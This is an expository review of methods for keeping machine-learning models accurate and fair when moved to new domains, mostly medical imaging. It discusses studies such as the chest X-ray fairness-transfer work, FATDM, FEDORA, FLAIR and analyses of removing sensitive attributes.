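*MASH-Bench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) compares alignment methods more clearly. It combines 6,968 incidents from four American databases of mass shootings and trains models to recognise those with the most victims from details such as the location and the attacker's age. Ordinary models found 68% to 89% of these severe incidents in each of the three smaller databases when it was held out. When the largest, the Gun Violence Archive, was held out, they found 20%, and only about one in 2,500 of the incidents they flagged was actually severe.

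DANN, which also trained on the archive's unlabelled records, raised detection of the most severe incidents by 28 percentage points, though most of the records it flagged were still false alarms. CORAL and a method that reweights source examples to resemble the target found none of these incidents. DANN's gain was statistically significant in the researchers' test, but the archive contains only two or eleven of the most severe incidents, depending on the definition, so the gain is about three incidents at most. The test doesn't account for this small number because it resampled experimental settings, not incidents.

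The archive's main problem was that it lacked the attacker's age, sex, race and mental health, and the type of place. When Sharma and Sharma deleted these five columns from the smaller databases, the models found no severe cases there either. Correcting for the archive's true base rates didn't help. An encoder that discards differences between domains cannot supply information missing from the new domain.

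## Does a model that is fair in training stay fair in a new place?

The bound on target error in the last section limits how often a model is wrong at a new hospital, but not how its errors are split between women and men. A model with equal error rates for both sexes where it was trained may therefore have unequal ones elsewhere. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of this. It is the preprint of the chest X-ray study in which a Stanford model developed a sex gap in Boston.

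### 3,456 models from one hospital

Yang and colleagues trained their main set of models on X-rays from a single Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR. Each model learned to recognise an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or an X-ray with no abnormality. The sensitive attribute was age, race, sex, or sex and race combined. For each pair of task and attribute, they ran six algorithms, each with 12 settings and three random seeds per setting, for a total of 3,456 models (4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3).

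The six algorithms were ordinary training, two methods that give more weight to underrepresented or badly served groups (resampling and Group-DRO), the adversarial methods DANN and CDANN, and a method that averages the network's weights during training. The training data came from only one hospital, so the adversary tried to predict the patient's group rather than the hospital.

The fairness gap is the difference between two groups in the rate of missed disease. This is the false negative rate for the three diseases and the false positive rate for "no abnormality", where a false positive means clearing an ill patient. The age comparison was between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40.

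On new images from the same hospital, ordinary training left age gaps of up to 30 percentage points. For enlarged hearts the gap was 20 points, and both Group-DRO and DANN could close it with a similar AUROC. The models with the most equal miss rates tended to have the least equal calibration. On the "no abnormality" task, the correlation between the miss-rate gap and the calibration gap was −0.85 for age and −0.73 for sex, which is broadly consistent with the theorems on incompatible criteria.

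The team also trained a logistic regression on each frozen encoder's features to predict the patient's group. Models whose features better predicted the group tended to have wider fairness gaps, with correlations from 0.59 (sex, collapsed lung) to 0.82 (age, no abnormality).

### Accuracy travelled, fairness often did not

The external test set combined the study's five other collections, including one from Stanford. For every task and attribute, models that ranked patients well in Boston also ranked patients well in the external set.

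Fairness was much less predictable. When the task was detecting fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would have worked very well. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50. It was negative in 5 of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, and in those cases a developer who picked the fairest model in Boston would have tended to pick one of the less fair models elsewhere. In another 3 pairs, the correlation was positive but below 0.5.

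### Splitting the external gap

To see where an external gap comes from, Yang and colleagues split it into the gap that already existed and the harm that the move did to each group:

external gap = internal gap + change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate.

In the Stanford example, the false positive rate for ill women was at first 0.1 points higher than for ill men, a difference that was not significant. (The preprint gives this gap as −0.1, but the calculation below only works if women had the higher rate.) In Boston the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap became 0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2 points, nearly all of it due to the move.

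The formula also helps to explain the negative correlations. Suppose a second model had been unfair to men at Stanford, with a miss rate 3 points lower for women, and the move harmed it in the same way. Its gap in Boston would be −3 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 points. It would therefore be almost perfectly fair in Boston, unlike the first model, which was fair at Stanford.

The split holds by arithmetic for any model, and it shows where the external gap arises but not why. Women in Boston might have had milder disease, or the scanner might have shown it differently. Still, the unequal effect of the move was a significant part of the external gap in every setting the team examined, so equalising error rates at the training site addresses only the internal part.

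### Choosing a model without external data

Developers usually have no labelled data from the new hospital, so Yang and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing a model from Boston data alone. They first discarded models whose AUROC fell more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model. They then compared each rule's choice with the model that had the smallest fairness gap at the new hospital, which can be identified only with labels from there.

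The team compared ways of choosing a model across 42 combinations of external collection, task and attribute. Choosing the model whose features revealed least about the patient's group gave a smaller average gap elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. When the team took the model with the smallest Boston gap from each algorithm, the DANN model had the smallest average gap elsewhere.

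One plausible reason is that the link between group and disease varies from hospital to hospital. A head that cannot easily infer a patient's age or sex from Z cannot rely on a link that holds only in Boston. Z may still contain this information, though. When Parikh's group ran DANN on X-rays, probes still predicted sex almost perfectly.

The evidence is weaker than the p-values, some as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, suggest. The test that Yang and colleagues used cannot produce a p-value that small from two sets of 42 numbers. They must have applied it to their 1,000 bootstrap averages, and taking more bootstrap samples makes such a p-value smaller. The 42 combinations are also not independent, because 16 of them come from Stanford, the only external collection that records race.

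### Conditions for carrying both over

The Boston models had one training hospital, so they could not learn what varies between hospitals. Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization*, ask what several training domains make possible. They measure the distance between two distributions by the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1. For any encoder and head,

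target error ≤ average training error + √2 × A + √2 × B.

A is the distance between the joint distributions of X and Y in the new domain and in the closest training domain. B is the largest distance between the joint distributions of Z and Y in any two training domains. Training cannot change A, which makes the bound easier to work with than the one behind domain-adversarial training, whose hidden third term can grow while the encoder learns. Developers can estimate B because it involves only labelled training data.

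However, the bound is loose when base rates differ, because B is at least as large as the distance between the domains' label distributions. For Mount Sinai and the NIH, whose pneumonia rates differ widely, that distance is about 0.40, which adds 57 percentage points to the bound whatever the encoder does. An encoder can reduce only the rest of B, by giving Z the same distribution in every training domain among patients with the same label. Pham and colleagues also prove that, as in domain adaptation, removing all information about the domain from Z forces errors when base rates differ.

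Their bound for fairness has the same form. They measure unfairness as the gap between women's and men's average scores among ill patients, plus the same gap among healthy patients. The distances now compare domains separately for ill women, healthy women, ill men and healthy men. If Z differs between two training domains by only 0.1 in each of these four groups, the last term is 0.57, out of a maximum possible unfairness of 2.

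Matching the distribution of Z across hospitals within each of the four combinations of class and sex is stricter than matching it within each of the two classes. Suppose Z is a single yes/no entry, "clouded lung", and half the ill patients at each hospital are women. At hospital A, Z is "yes" for 80% of ill women and 80% of ill men. At hospital B, it is "yes" for 70% of ill women and 90% of ill men. Among all ill patients, Z is "yes" 80% of the time at both hospitals, so a class-conditional adversary cannot distinguish the hospitals for this class. But a classifier head that flags clouded lungs has no gap in true positive rates between women and men at A, and a gap of 20 percentage points at B.

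Pham and colleagues also prove when fairness transfers exactly. The new domain must be a mixture of the training domains, such as a hospital whose patients are drawn from hospitals A and B in some proportion. If Z has the same distribution at every training hospital within each cell, the new hospital's equalised odds gap equals the gap in training. Base rates may differ, because equalised odds is measured separately for ill and healthy patients. This fits the Parikh group's result that class-conditional invariance still holds when prevalence changes. For accuracy to transfer exactly, the training hospitals must also have equal base rates, and Z must have the same distribution within each class.

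The mixture condition is the demanding one. A hospital with a new kind of scanner is not a mixture of hospitals with old ones.

### Density matching in two stages

An adversarial version of this idea needs one adversary for each class and one for each combination of class and group. With two classes, that means six adversaries for two groups and ten for four age groups. Pham and colleagues expected such training to be unstable, so their method, FATDM, uses translated images instead of adversaries.

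The first stage trains image-translation networks (StarGAN or CycleGAN) to turn an X-ray from one domain into one that looks like it came from another. One translator keeps the label, and a second keeps both the label and the group. In the second stage, the encoder learns to give an X-ray and its two translations the same average Z by minimising the squared distance between them. If the translators reproduce each domain's distribution exactly and can be inverted, this makes Z invariant within each class and each cell. The translators contain adversaries, but these no longer compete with the encoder. Separate loss terms penalise wrong predictions and unequal odds.

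FATDM was tested on the Boston collection. For detecting enlarged hearts, the domains were four age bands and S was sex. The model was trained on three bands and tested on the fourth. For detecting fluid in the lungs, the domains were images rotated by different angles and S was age. Competing methods, including DANN, CDANN and invariant risk minimisation, were also trained with a fairness penalty. FATDM had the best trade-off between accuracy and equalised odds in the unseen domain, with either kind of translator. The other methods were often fair in the training domains but less fair in the new one.

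But all the images came from one hospital, so this is weak evidence about new places. The over-80 group is also not a mixture of the younger age groups, so the guarantee of perfect transfer does not cover the test that held it out.

### Separating content, style and group

Another way to prepare a model for unseen domains is to disentangle the factors that vary and then vary them deliberately. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) consider two changes at once in *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously*. The look of the images may change, for example from photographs to paintings, and so may the link between label and group. In their example, most men in one domain's kitchen pictures are not cooking, while in another domain most are.

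Earlier work mostly handled one kind of change or needed data from the new place. According to Zhao and colleagues, *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) covers changes in the inputs, the base rates and the mix of groups, but uses data from the new place.

The FEDORA method has three encoders, which produce a semantic block (what the label depends on), a sensitive block and a style block. A decoder rebuilds the image from all three, and a small classifier predicts the group from the sensitive block. To create a new training image, FEDORA keeps the semantic block, draws the other two at random and decodes the result. The label stays the same while the group and the style change. The final classifier must give similar predictions for the original and the new image, and must give positive predictions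 to both groups at similar rates, on original and new images alike. The weights on these two conditions rise whenever the classifier violates them.

FEDORA's final classifier takes the whole image as input, whereas the Flexibly Fair VAE withholds the sensitive block from its classifier. FEDORA uses the blocks only to generate varied images.

Zhao and colleagues tested it on FairFace, a collection of faces, and on a collection of online photographs. In FairFace, the domains were seven races, S was gender and the label was whether the person was at least 50. In the online photographs, the domains were periods of years, S was whether the picture came from North America and the label was indoors or outdoors. The table gives averages over the unseen domains. A parity score of 1 is perfectly fair, and accuracy is in per cent.

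| Method | Faces: parity | Faces: accuracy | Photographs: parity | Photographs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.51 | 93.1 | 0.80 | 68.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.43 | 92.5 | 0.78 | 68.9 |
| Environment inference | 0.64 | 87.8 | 0.83 | 66.0 |
| FarconVAE | 0.66 | 88.5 | 0.81 | 65.9 |
| FATDM | 0.67 | 92.5 | 0.84 | 80.2 |
| FEDORA | 0.70 | 93.4 | 0.92 | 83.1 |

FEDORA's lead over FATDM on faces is small compared with the variation between runs, which reached 0.17 in one domain. Its lead on the photographs is more convincing. The method relies on the assumption that the semantic and sensitive factors look the same everywhere, and that only style and the link between label and group change. A disease that looks different on a new scanner would satisfy this assumption only if the style block captured the difference.

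### Prototypes for each group

*Learning Fair Invariant Representations under Covariate and Correlation Shifts Simultaneously* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combines disentanglement with the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues. Its method, FLAIR, splits an image into content and style and keeps only the content. It then fits a set of prototypes to each group's content codes and replaces each person's code with a weighted average of their group's prototypes. Training pushes the two groups to use corresponding prototypes equally often.

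They tested FLAIR on rotated and coloured digits, police stops in five parts of New York, and FairFace. S is colour for the digits and gender for the other two. The label is whether officers frisked the person in the police data, and whether the person is over 60 in FairFace. The table gives the demographic parity gap in percentage points and accuracy in per cent, averaged over unseen domains. DDG is a disentanglement method with no fairness term.

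| Method | Digits: gap | Digits: accuracy | Stops: gap | Stops: accuracy | Faces: gap | Faces: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.1 | 96.6 | 11.3 | 62.6 | 2.6 | 94.1 |
| DANN | 21.6 | 95.0 | 13.0 | 61.5 | 8.2 | 83.9 |
| DDG | 20.9 | 97.4 | 10.9 | 63.5 | 2.3 | 97.5 |
| FATDM | 16.5 | 91.8 | 8.2 | 60.2 | 1.7 | 95.2 |
| FLAIR | 15.7 | 91.9 | 7.3 | 60.7 | 0.7 | 97.1 |

DANN did badly here and well in the X-ray study because its adversary removed a different variable in each, and removing one does little to remove the other. Yang and colleagues used the adversary to remove the patient's group from the representation, whereas this comparison used it to remove the domain. Removing the domain does not train the encoder to treat men and women alike, and on faces the gap became three times as wide as with ordinary training. DDG also made predictions more accurate but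 hardly fairer.

Removing both lowered accuracy on the digits. Colour and label are correlated in most of the digit domains, so even a perfect classifier would have a parity gap, and the methods that narrowed the gap lost about five points of accuracy.

### A harder benchmark

Most of these tests use improvised datasets. When each race in FairFace is treated as a domain, for example, the images differ much less between domains than they might between scanners or cameras. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with larger differences, made up of 100,000 faces in four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches). Sixty-six paid annotators labelled 15 attributes, and at least three people judged every image. The link between attributes such as age and gender also varies between styles.

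Six fairness-aware methods were trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. With age as the label and gender as the sensitive attribute S, all six were less accurate than on FairFace. FEDORA's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 82.2%, and its parity gap grew from 10.5 to 12.5 points. FLAIR's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 82.3%, and its gap grew from 10.1 to 13.0 points.

All six fairness-aware methods scored below the accuracy of about 88% that a useless classifier can reach on this label. In a separate test on the same label, Group-DRO scored 88.2% with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of under 4 out of 100, so it must have called almost nobody elderly.

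The benchmark also casts doubt on earlier results. FLAIR's parity gap on FairFace was 0.7 points in its own paper but 10.1 points in the benchmark. Three of the people who developed FLAIR worked on both papers. The two papers may use different age cut-offs, but a gap that can change this much with the set-up is a poor basis for ranking methods.

### The fairest detector was not the most invariant

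So far, hiding the group has gone together with fairness in new places. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear exception. The task is to tell real faces from AI-generated ones, and the groups are six combinations of sex and skin tone. Many existing detectors wrongly flag real pictures of dark-skinned people as fake more often than those of other people.

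Their method, IIL, applies invariant risk minimisation, treating sets of groups as the domains. For each batch of images, it freezes the detector and assigns the six groups to domains so that the detector's losses differ as much as possible between domains. It then updates the detector to lower the invariance penalty on that split, along with penalties for unequal false positive rates and unequal rates of "fake" predictions. It also samples the six groups equally often.

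On a test set of 329,309 images, IIL had the highest AUROC of 11 detectors, at 0.994. Its true and false positive rates each differed by at most 1.5 points between any two of the six groups. PG-FDD, an earlier fairness-aware detector, had the next smallest maximum difference, at 9.6 points.

Ezeakunne and colleagues then used a linear probe to predict which of the six groups a person belonged to from each detector's features. Always guessing the largest group would be right 17.0% of the time. The probe's accuracy was 41.1% on features from IIL, the fairest detector, and 22.1% on those from PG-FDD, its closest rival, so IIL kept far more information about the group. The paper describes IIL's features as somewhat harder to decode than those of a third detector, DAG-FDD, but reports a lower accuracy for DAG-FDD, 37.7%.

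Predictive invariance allows this, but much of the fairness probably came from the penalties that target it directly. In smaller runs without the invariance term, those penalties made the detector call every image fake, which equalises the error rates but makes the detector useless. The invariance term seems to have kept training stable while the other penalties narrowed the gap. Learning the split instead of using the original six groups reduced the gap only slightly, from 7.0 points to 6.5.

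There are reasons to discount the exact figures. The team apparently used the test set to choose its final version of the detector, because the fairness score behind that choice matches the one from the test results. When the team tested IIL on four of the benchmark's source collections one at a time, its widest gap ranged from 5.6 to 24.1 points, though this was still the smallest among the 11 detectors on each collection. Even this was not a test in a new place, as Ezeakunne and colleagues acknowledge, because the training data covered the same sources. Some of the groups are also tiny. On one collection, several detectors' gaps are exact multiples of 12.5 points, which suggests that one group contained only eight images of one kind.

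### Who has to record the group?

All these methods need the label Y in training. They differ in what else they need.

| Method | Group labels in training | Domain labels in training | Group of each new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN in the X-ray study | Yes | No, one hospital | No |
| FATDM | Yes | Yes | No |
| FEDORA | Yes | Only to choose settings | No |
| FLAIR | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the method is defined |
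| IIL | Yes, sex and skin tone | No | No |

FLAIR requires data on each person's group, so it could be unusable where the law forbids decision-makers from using sex or race, and it fails for anyone whose group was not recorded.

Checking whether a model stays fair also requires group labels from the new place. Of the six X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used, only those from Boston and Stanford record race, so they could not compute a race gap for the Spanish or Vietnamese patients. At the time of the preprint, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require tests on data from outside sources. Yang and colleagues argue for monitoring each group's results after deployment instead of relying on a developer's assurance that the model was fair when tested.

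## When is removing the variable better than leaving it in?

In the Boston X-ray study by Yang and colleagues, the models that encoded the least information about a patient's group tended to be the fairest at other hospitals, but the MEDFAIR benchmark found no reliable gain from removing such information on ten medical datasets. Jones and colleagues offer a theory that could explain both results, in which removing S can raise accuracy only if the training data contain a link between S and the label that is absent from the data the model is later used on.

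### Effective and harmless removal

Jones and colleagues split each input into X_D, the features that the disease causes, and X_S, the features that the patient's group causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_D might be the lesion and X_S the colour of the surrounding skin. Data are *unbiased* if X_S adds nothing to a prediction of Y that already uses X_D.

Let Z_ord be the representation that ordinary training produces and Z_inv a marginally invariant one. Removal is *effective* if, on the training data,

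I(S;Z_ord) > I(S;Z_inv) = 0,

which means that ordinary training would have encoded S and the invariant method does not. Removal is *harmless* if, on the test data,

I(Y;Z_inv) = I(Y;X_D,X_S),

which means that Z_inv holds everything the input reveals about the label. The proof that removal cannot be both when the training and test data share one distribution has four steps:

1. Z_inv must ignore X_S, because X_S reveals the group. It therefore depends on X_D alone.
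2. Ordinary training keeps the features that help to predict Y and drops the rest, so it encodes S only if X_S helps. If removal is effective, the training data must therefore be biased.
3. The information in the input is I(Y;X_D) + I(Y;X_S|X_D), and Z_inv can hold at most the first term. If removal is harmless, the second term must be zero on the test data, so the test data must be unbiased.
4. One distribution cannot be both biased and unbiased.

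For example, if the lesion carries 0.5 bits about the diagnosis and skin colour adds 0.1, an invariant Z loses at least 0.1 bits. The argument holds for any type of network and any source of bias. Zhao and Gordon's bound covers only differences in base rates, but unlike this proof, it gives the size of the loss.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Step 2 describes an ideal network with unlimited data, but real networks also encode variables that are useless for their task. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognise objects using only colour photographs, so nothing in its training required it to distinguish colour from greyscale. A linear probe on its features could still do so with 82% accuracy. Jones and colleagues accept that removal might help in such cases by simplifying what the network has to learn, especially when data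 are scarce, but they doubt that this matters for large networks trained on large datasets.

Step 1 has a gap, because an encoder can use X_S and still produce a Z that is independent of S. Suppose a disease enlarges a gland from 6 to 8 mm in men and from 4 to 6 mm in women, and 20% of each sex are ill. A 6 mm gland indicates illness in a woman but not in a man. If Z records only whether the gland is large for the patient's sex, it predicts the disease perfectly and contains no information about sex. An ordinary network might instead store gland size and sex separately. Replacing its Z with the sex-relative one would be effective and harmless, even with identical training and test data.

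The practical conclusion still holds despite this objection. The encoder computes Z from X, so Z cannot contain more information about Y than X does. With enough data, a model trained to remove S can at best match a well-trained ordinary model on data from the training distribution.

### Three sources of bias

Jones and colleagues describe three ways in which X_S can become useful for predicting the recorded label. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give a medical example of each:

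- **Presentation.** The disease looks different in different groups. Clinics in one area refer patients for ultrasound later than clinics in another, so the scans from that area show more advanced disease.
- **Prevalence.** The disease is more common in one group. Unequal access to healthcare, for instance, makes it more common among patients of one race.
- **Annotation.** The same disease gets different labels in different groups. A language model extracts the labels from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in one language than in another.

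Each of these differences could also be legitimate, as when a disease is more common in men for biological reasons. We cannot tell from the data whether they are, because opposing causal explanations can fit the same records equally well. Jones and Glocker call this the "no fair lunch" problem and conclude that a medical expert has to judge which links to keep.

The source of the bias also determines which form of invariance a good feature satisfies. Suppose a clouded lung is a perfect sign of a disease that affects 40 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men.

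If half the ill women are missing from the data, 25% of the remaining women and 40% of the men have clouded lungs. An adversary that enforces marginal invariance would penalise clouding, even though it predicts illness perfectly, while a class-conditional adversary would not. If all the ill women are present but half are labelled "healthy", the class-conditional adversary would penalise clouding and the marginal one would not, because clouding is equally common in both sexes but, among patients labelled healthy, appears in 25% of women and no men. If half the ill women's images are blurred, clouding satisfies both forms of invariance as long as it remains visible. The blur satisfies neither, so either adversary would remove the blur and keep the clouding.

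### Subgroup separability

A model can treat groups differently only if it can tell them apart. *Subgroup separability* measures how easily it can do so from the raw input. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, show why this matters by writing the prediction for an input x as a weighted average over groups:

P(Y|x) = sum over s of P(Y|x,s) × P(s|x).

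Suppose X-rays with clear signs of pneumonia are labelled positive for every man but only 40% of women, because doctors missed the rest. A model that detects sex outputs 1.0 for the men and 0.4 for the women, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it misses all the women. If half the patients are women and the model cannot detect sex, it outputs 0.7 for everybody and finds every case. If 90% are women, it outputs 0.46 and misses everybody. Comparing outputs between the sexes would reveal the bias only in the model that detects sex.

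They trained networks to predict S directly from images in five medical datasets. The table gives the AUROC.

| Images | Sex | Age (under 60 or not) | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs (PAPILA) | 0.64 | 0.81 | – |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.72 | 0.80 | – |
| Skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k) | – | – | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays, Boston | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

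They then relabelled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained new models and tested them on the original labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly for either group where separability was below 0.9, but above 0.9 it tended to fall more for the mislabelled group. When S is hard to detect, ordinary training already pools the groups, much as removal is meant to do, so removal has less to correct.

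### The experiments

Jones and colleagues tested removal on these eleven pairs of dataset and attribute. For each pair, they made three biased versions of the training data by taking half of the ill patients in one group and either reducing the sharpness of their images (presentation), deleting the patients (prevalence) or relabelling them as healthy (annotation). They trained ordinary networks, an adversarial method and a class-conditional adversarial method on the original data and on each biased version, with five random seeds, for a total of 660 runs (11 × 4 × 3 × 5). Every test set was free of the added bias.

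When the training data had no added bias either, the adversarial method was about as accurate as ordinary training or less accurate, for both groups and all eleven pairs, which fits the theory. The losses were largest where S was hardest to detect, perhaps because adversarial training could then hide S only by damaging features also needed for diagnosis.

With biased training data, removing S beat ordinary training only when the bias was in presentation and S was easy to see. In that case, it helped the group with the blurred images. It helped little under prevalence or annotation bias, and when S was hard to see, it lowered accuracy under all three kinds of bias. The class-conditional method showed the same pattern.

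The result for presentation bias matches the clouded-lung example. In that example, class-conditional invariance should also help under prevalence bias, and marginal invariance under annotation bias, but neither did here. One possible reason is that the original datasets were already biased. Jones and colleagues treated them as unbiased, but acknowledge that real datasets usually contain some bias. Another is that they kept the adversary's weight, λ, fixed across datasets, at 1.0 for the marginal method and 0.05 for the class-conditional one.

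Separability is also confounded with image type in these experiments, since all six pairs above 0.9 are chest X-rays and all five below it are eye or skin pictures. PAPILA, which has the least separable pair, is also the smallest dataset, so the adversary may have done badly there because it had few images to learn from.

### Coloured digits

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced the adversarial method that Jones and colleagues tested, and reported clear gains. They gave each of the ten handwritten digits its own typical colour in training and assigned colours at random in the test set. An ordinary network learned the colours and did badly on the test. Their network did about as well as one trained on greyscale images, which contain no colour.

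This coloured-digit test suits removal almost perfectly because colour is very easy to detect, the link between colour and digit disappears at test time, and a network can discard colour without losing any information about a digit's shape.

Even here, the removal was probably incomplete. In training each digit had its own colour, so the digit largely predicted the colour. If Z had been fully independent of colour in training, it would have contained almost no information about the digit, yet the network recognised the digits. Parikh and colleagues suggest that many reported gains from removal depend on such incompleteness, and this example is consistent with that.

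### Colour and greyscale photographs

Wang and colleagues built a similar test, called CIFAR-10S or CIFAR-S, from natural photographs and got the opposite result. The training set has ten classes of object with 5,000 images each. In five classes, 95% of the images are in colour and the rest are greyscale, and in the other five the proportions are reversed. The test set has every image in both colour and greyscale. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the two versions.

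| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5 |
| Sampling rare combinations more often | 89.1 |
| Adversary, maximum-entropy type | 83.8 |
| Adversary, gradient reversal | 84.1 |
| Separate classifier for each domain, scores added | 92.0 |

A lack of separability cannot explain the failure, because a probe identified colour images from the ordinary network's features with 99.0% accuracy. After adversarial training, its accuracy was still 78.2%. Two other differences from the coloured digits probably matter more.

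The 82% probe result suggests that the features that identify an object in a photograph also help to show whether the picture is in colour, so removing information about colour damages information about the object. Wang and colleagues found that the adversary blurred the boundaries between classes as well as between domains. The base rates make this worse, because a Z that identified the class perfectly would also predict the domain correctly for 95% of training images. The adversary therefore pushes the encoder to confuse mostly-colour classes with mostly-greyscale ones.

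There was also less to gain, because the bias had lowered accuracy by only about four points. The ordinary network scored 89.0% on colour images, and a network trained only on greyscale images scored 93.0% on the same images. In the other test, by contrast, colour was enough to identify almost every training digit.

The best-performing method kept S in the model. It trains one classifier on colour images and another on greyscale images, then adds their scores. Because the domain is constant within each classifier's training data, neither classifier can learn to use it to predict the class. The method needs the domain label only in training, but it does not hide S from anyone who receives Z.

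Medical benchmarks such as MEDFAIR mostly split one dataset at random into training and test images, so any bias in the training images is also present in the test images and still helps prediction. Removing the variable should therefore not raise accuracy on such a test set.

### Counterfactual invariance

One can choose the form of invariance based on the causal structure of the data, rather than always removing S. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) starts from a stress test in which an analyst changes something irrelevant in an input, such as the gender of a sentence's subject, and checks whether the prediction changes. A model is *counterfactually invariant* to S if its prediction for each input would have been the same had S been different.

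Nobody can observe how a woman's X-ray would have looked if she had been a man, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that can be tested on ordinary data. If the label causes the input, as a disease causes shadows on an X-ray, a counterfactually invariant prediction is independent of S among cases with the same label. If the input causes the label, as when living conditions raise the risk of heart disease, and S and the label share a common cause, the prediction is independent of S overall.

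Veitch and colleagues found in their experiments that penalising the wrong form of dependence can do harm. Behnam and Wang make the same point about their three causal structures. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) distinguishes cases where inputs cause outcomes from cases where outcomes cause inputs, and shows that the possible biases differ between them. When inputs cause outcomes, groups can differ in their inputs or in the outcome that follows from the same input.

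The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A model can have equal error rates for men and women and still change its prediction for an individual whose recorded sex changes.

### When fairness and robustness agree

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, prove that fairness and accuracy under shift can require the same model. They make four assumptions:

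- The disease and the patient's sex both affect the X-ray.
- Disease and sex are correlated, but neither causes the other.
- The disease acts on the image only through certain features, which a network can recover from the image.
- The training data include ill and healthy patients of both sexes.

If a model's predictions have the same distribution for both sexes among ill patients, and likewise among healthy ones, its average loss stays the same when the link between sex and disease changes but the overall disease rate and everything else do not. The average loss weights the losses for ill women, ill men, healthy women and healthy men by the size of each group. If the loss is 0.2 for ill patients of either sex and 0.1 for healthy ones, and 30% of patients are ill, the average is 0.13 whatever the share of women among the ill and the healthy.

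The converse holds for the best such model. Among models with a constant loss across these populations, the one with the lowest loss predicts only from the disease features, which have the same distribution for both sexes given the diagnosis. A developer who cares about accuracy across all these populations therefore loses no accuracy by requiring equalised odds. This model violates demographic parity wherever sex and disease are correlated.

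Makar and D'Amour tested this on 21,232 chest X-ray studies from Stanford, showing either pneumonia or no abnormality. They sampled the training data so that 90% of pneumonia patients were women and 90% of healthy patients were men, then varied the link between sex and pneumonia across six test sets. The ordinary network had the highest AUROC when the link in the test set matched the one in training, but its AUROC fell quickly as the link weakened and reversed.

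A network trained with a penalty that matched the overall distributions of Z for men and women used sex in the opposite direction. This is direct evidence that an encoder can use S to make its output look independent of S, a possibility that step 1 of the futility proof rules out.

Two other penalties were designed to achieve equalised odds. One matched the distributions for men and women separately among ill and healthy patients, but still left some dependence on sex. Ill men made up only 3% of the training data, or about two images in a batch of 64, too few to estimate a distribution. The other reweighted the patients so that sex and disease became unrelated, then matched the overall distributions for men and women. Each ill man counted 6.6 times and each ill woman 0.38 times. This network scored lower than the ordinary network on data like the training set, but did best where the link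 between sex and disease differed most from training.

The assumptions exclude presentation bias, the one case where Jones and colleagues found a gain. Makar and D'Amour's example is that heart conditions look very different on a child's electrocardiogram than on an adult's. The prevalence result is harder to reconcile, because Makar and D'Amour found that the right penalty does help in that case. However, the link between sex and disease was much stronger in their one dataset, and they selected the penalty's weight for that dataset.

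### Why two X-ray studies disagree

Yang and colleagues found adversarial removal useful across hospitals, while Jones and colleagues found it mostly useless or harmful. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because most of the Yang evidence comes from chest X-rays, where separability is high and where removal also did best in the Jones study. On skin images, Yang and colleagues found that ordinary training produced gaps of under 2 percentage points between groups, so there was little gap for removal to close.

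Yang and colleagues measured the gap between groups in rates of missed disease, while Jones and colleagues measured each group's accuracy. Suppose a model misses 20% of ill men and 30% of ill women, and removing the variable changes both rates to 28%. The gap disappears, but the rate for men rises by eight points while the rate for women falls by only two. This is *levelling down*, in which groups become equal mainly because one of them does worse. The AUROC cut-off in the Yang study guarded against severe cases, but a model with a small loss for one group could still pass it.

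The shifts also differed. Moving from Boston to Stanford or Hanoi changes the patients, the scanners and the labelling at once. Jones and colleagues changed one thing at a time and tested on images from the same source as the training data. With this design they could tell which bias caused a result, but they may have missed the benefit of removal when several biases act together.

Model selection probably favoured removal in the Yang study, which chose among 12 settings for each algorithm, task and attribute. Jones and colleagues gave removal less chance to succeed by using a single adversary weight for all eleven pairs. Neither study tests whether removal would still help X-ray models at a new hospital if developers chose the settings for accuracy in the worst-served group.

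A decisive test would need biased training data and unbiased test data from real patients. Jones and colleagues point out that researchers rarely know all the biases in their data, and that anyone who had an unbiased dataset could train on it instead.
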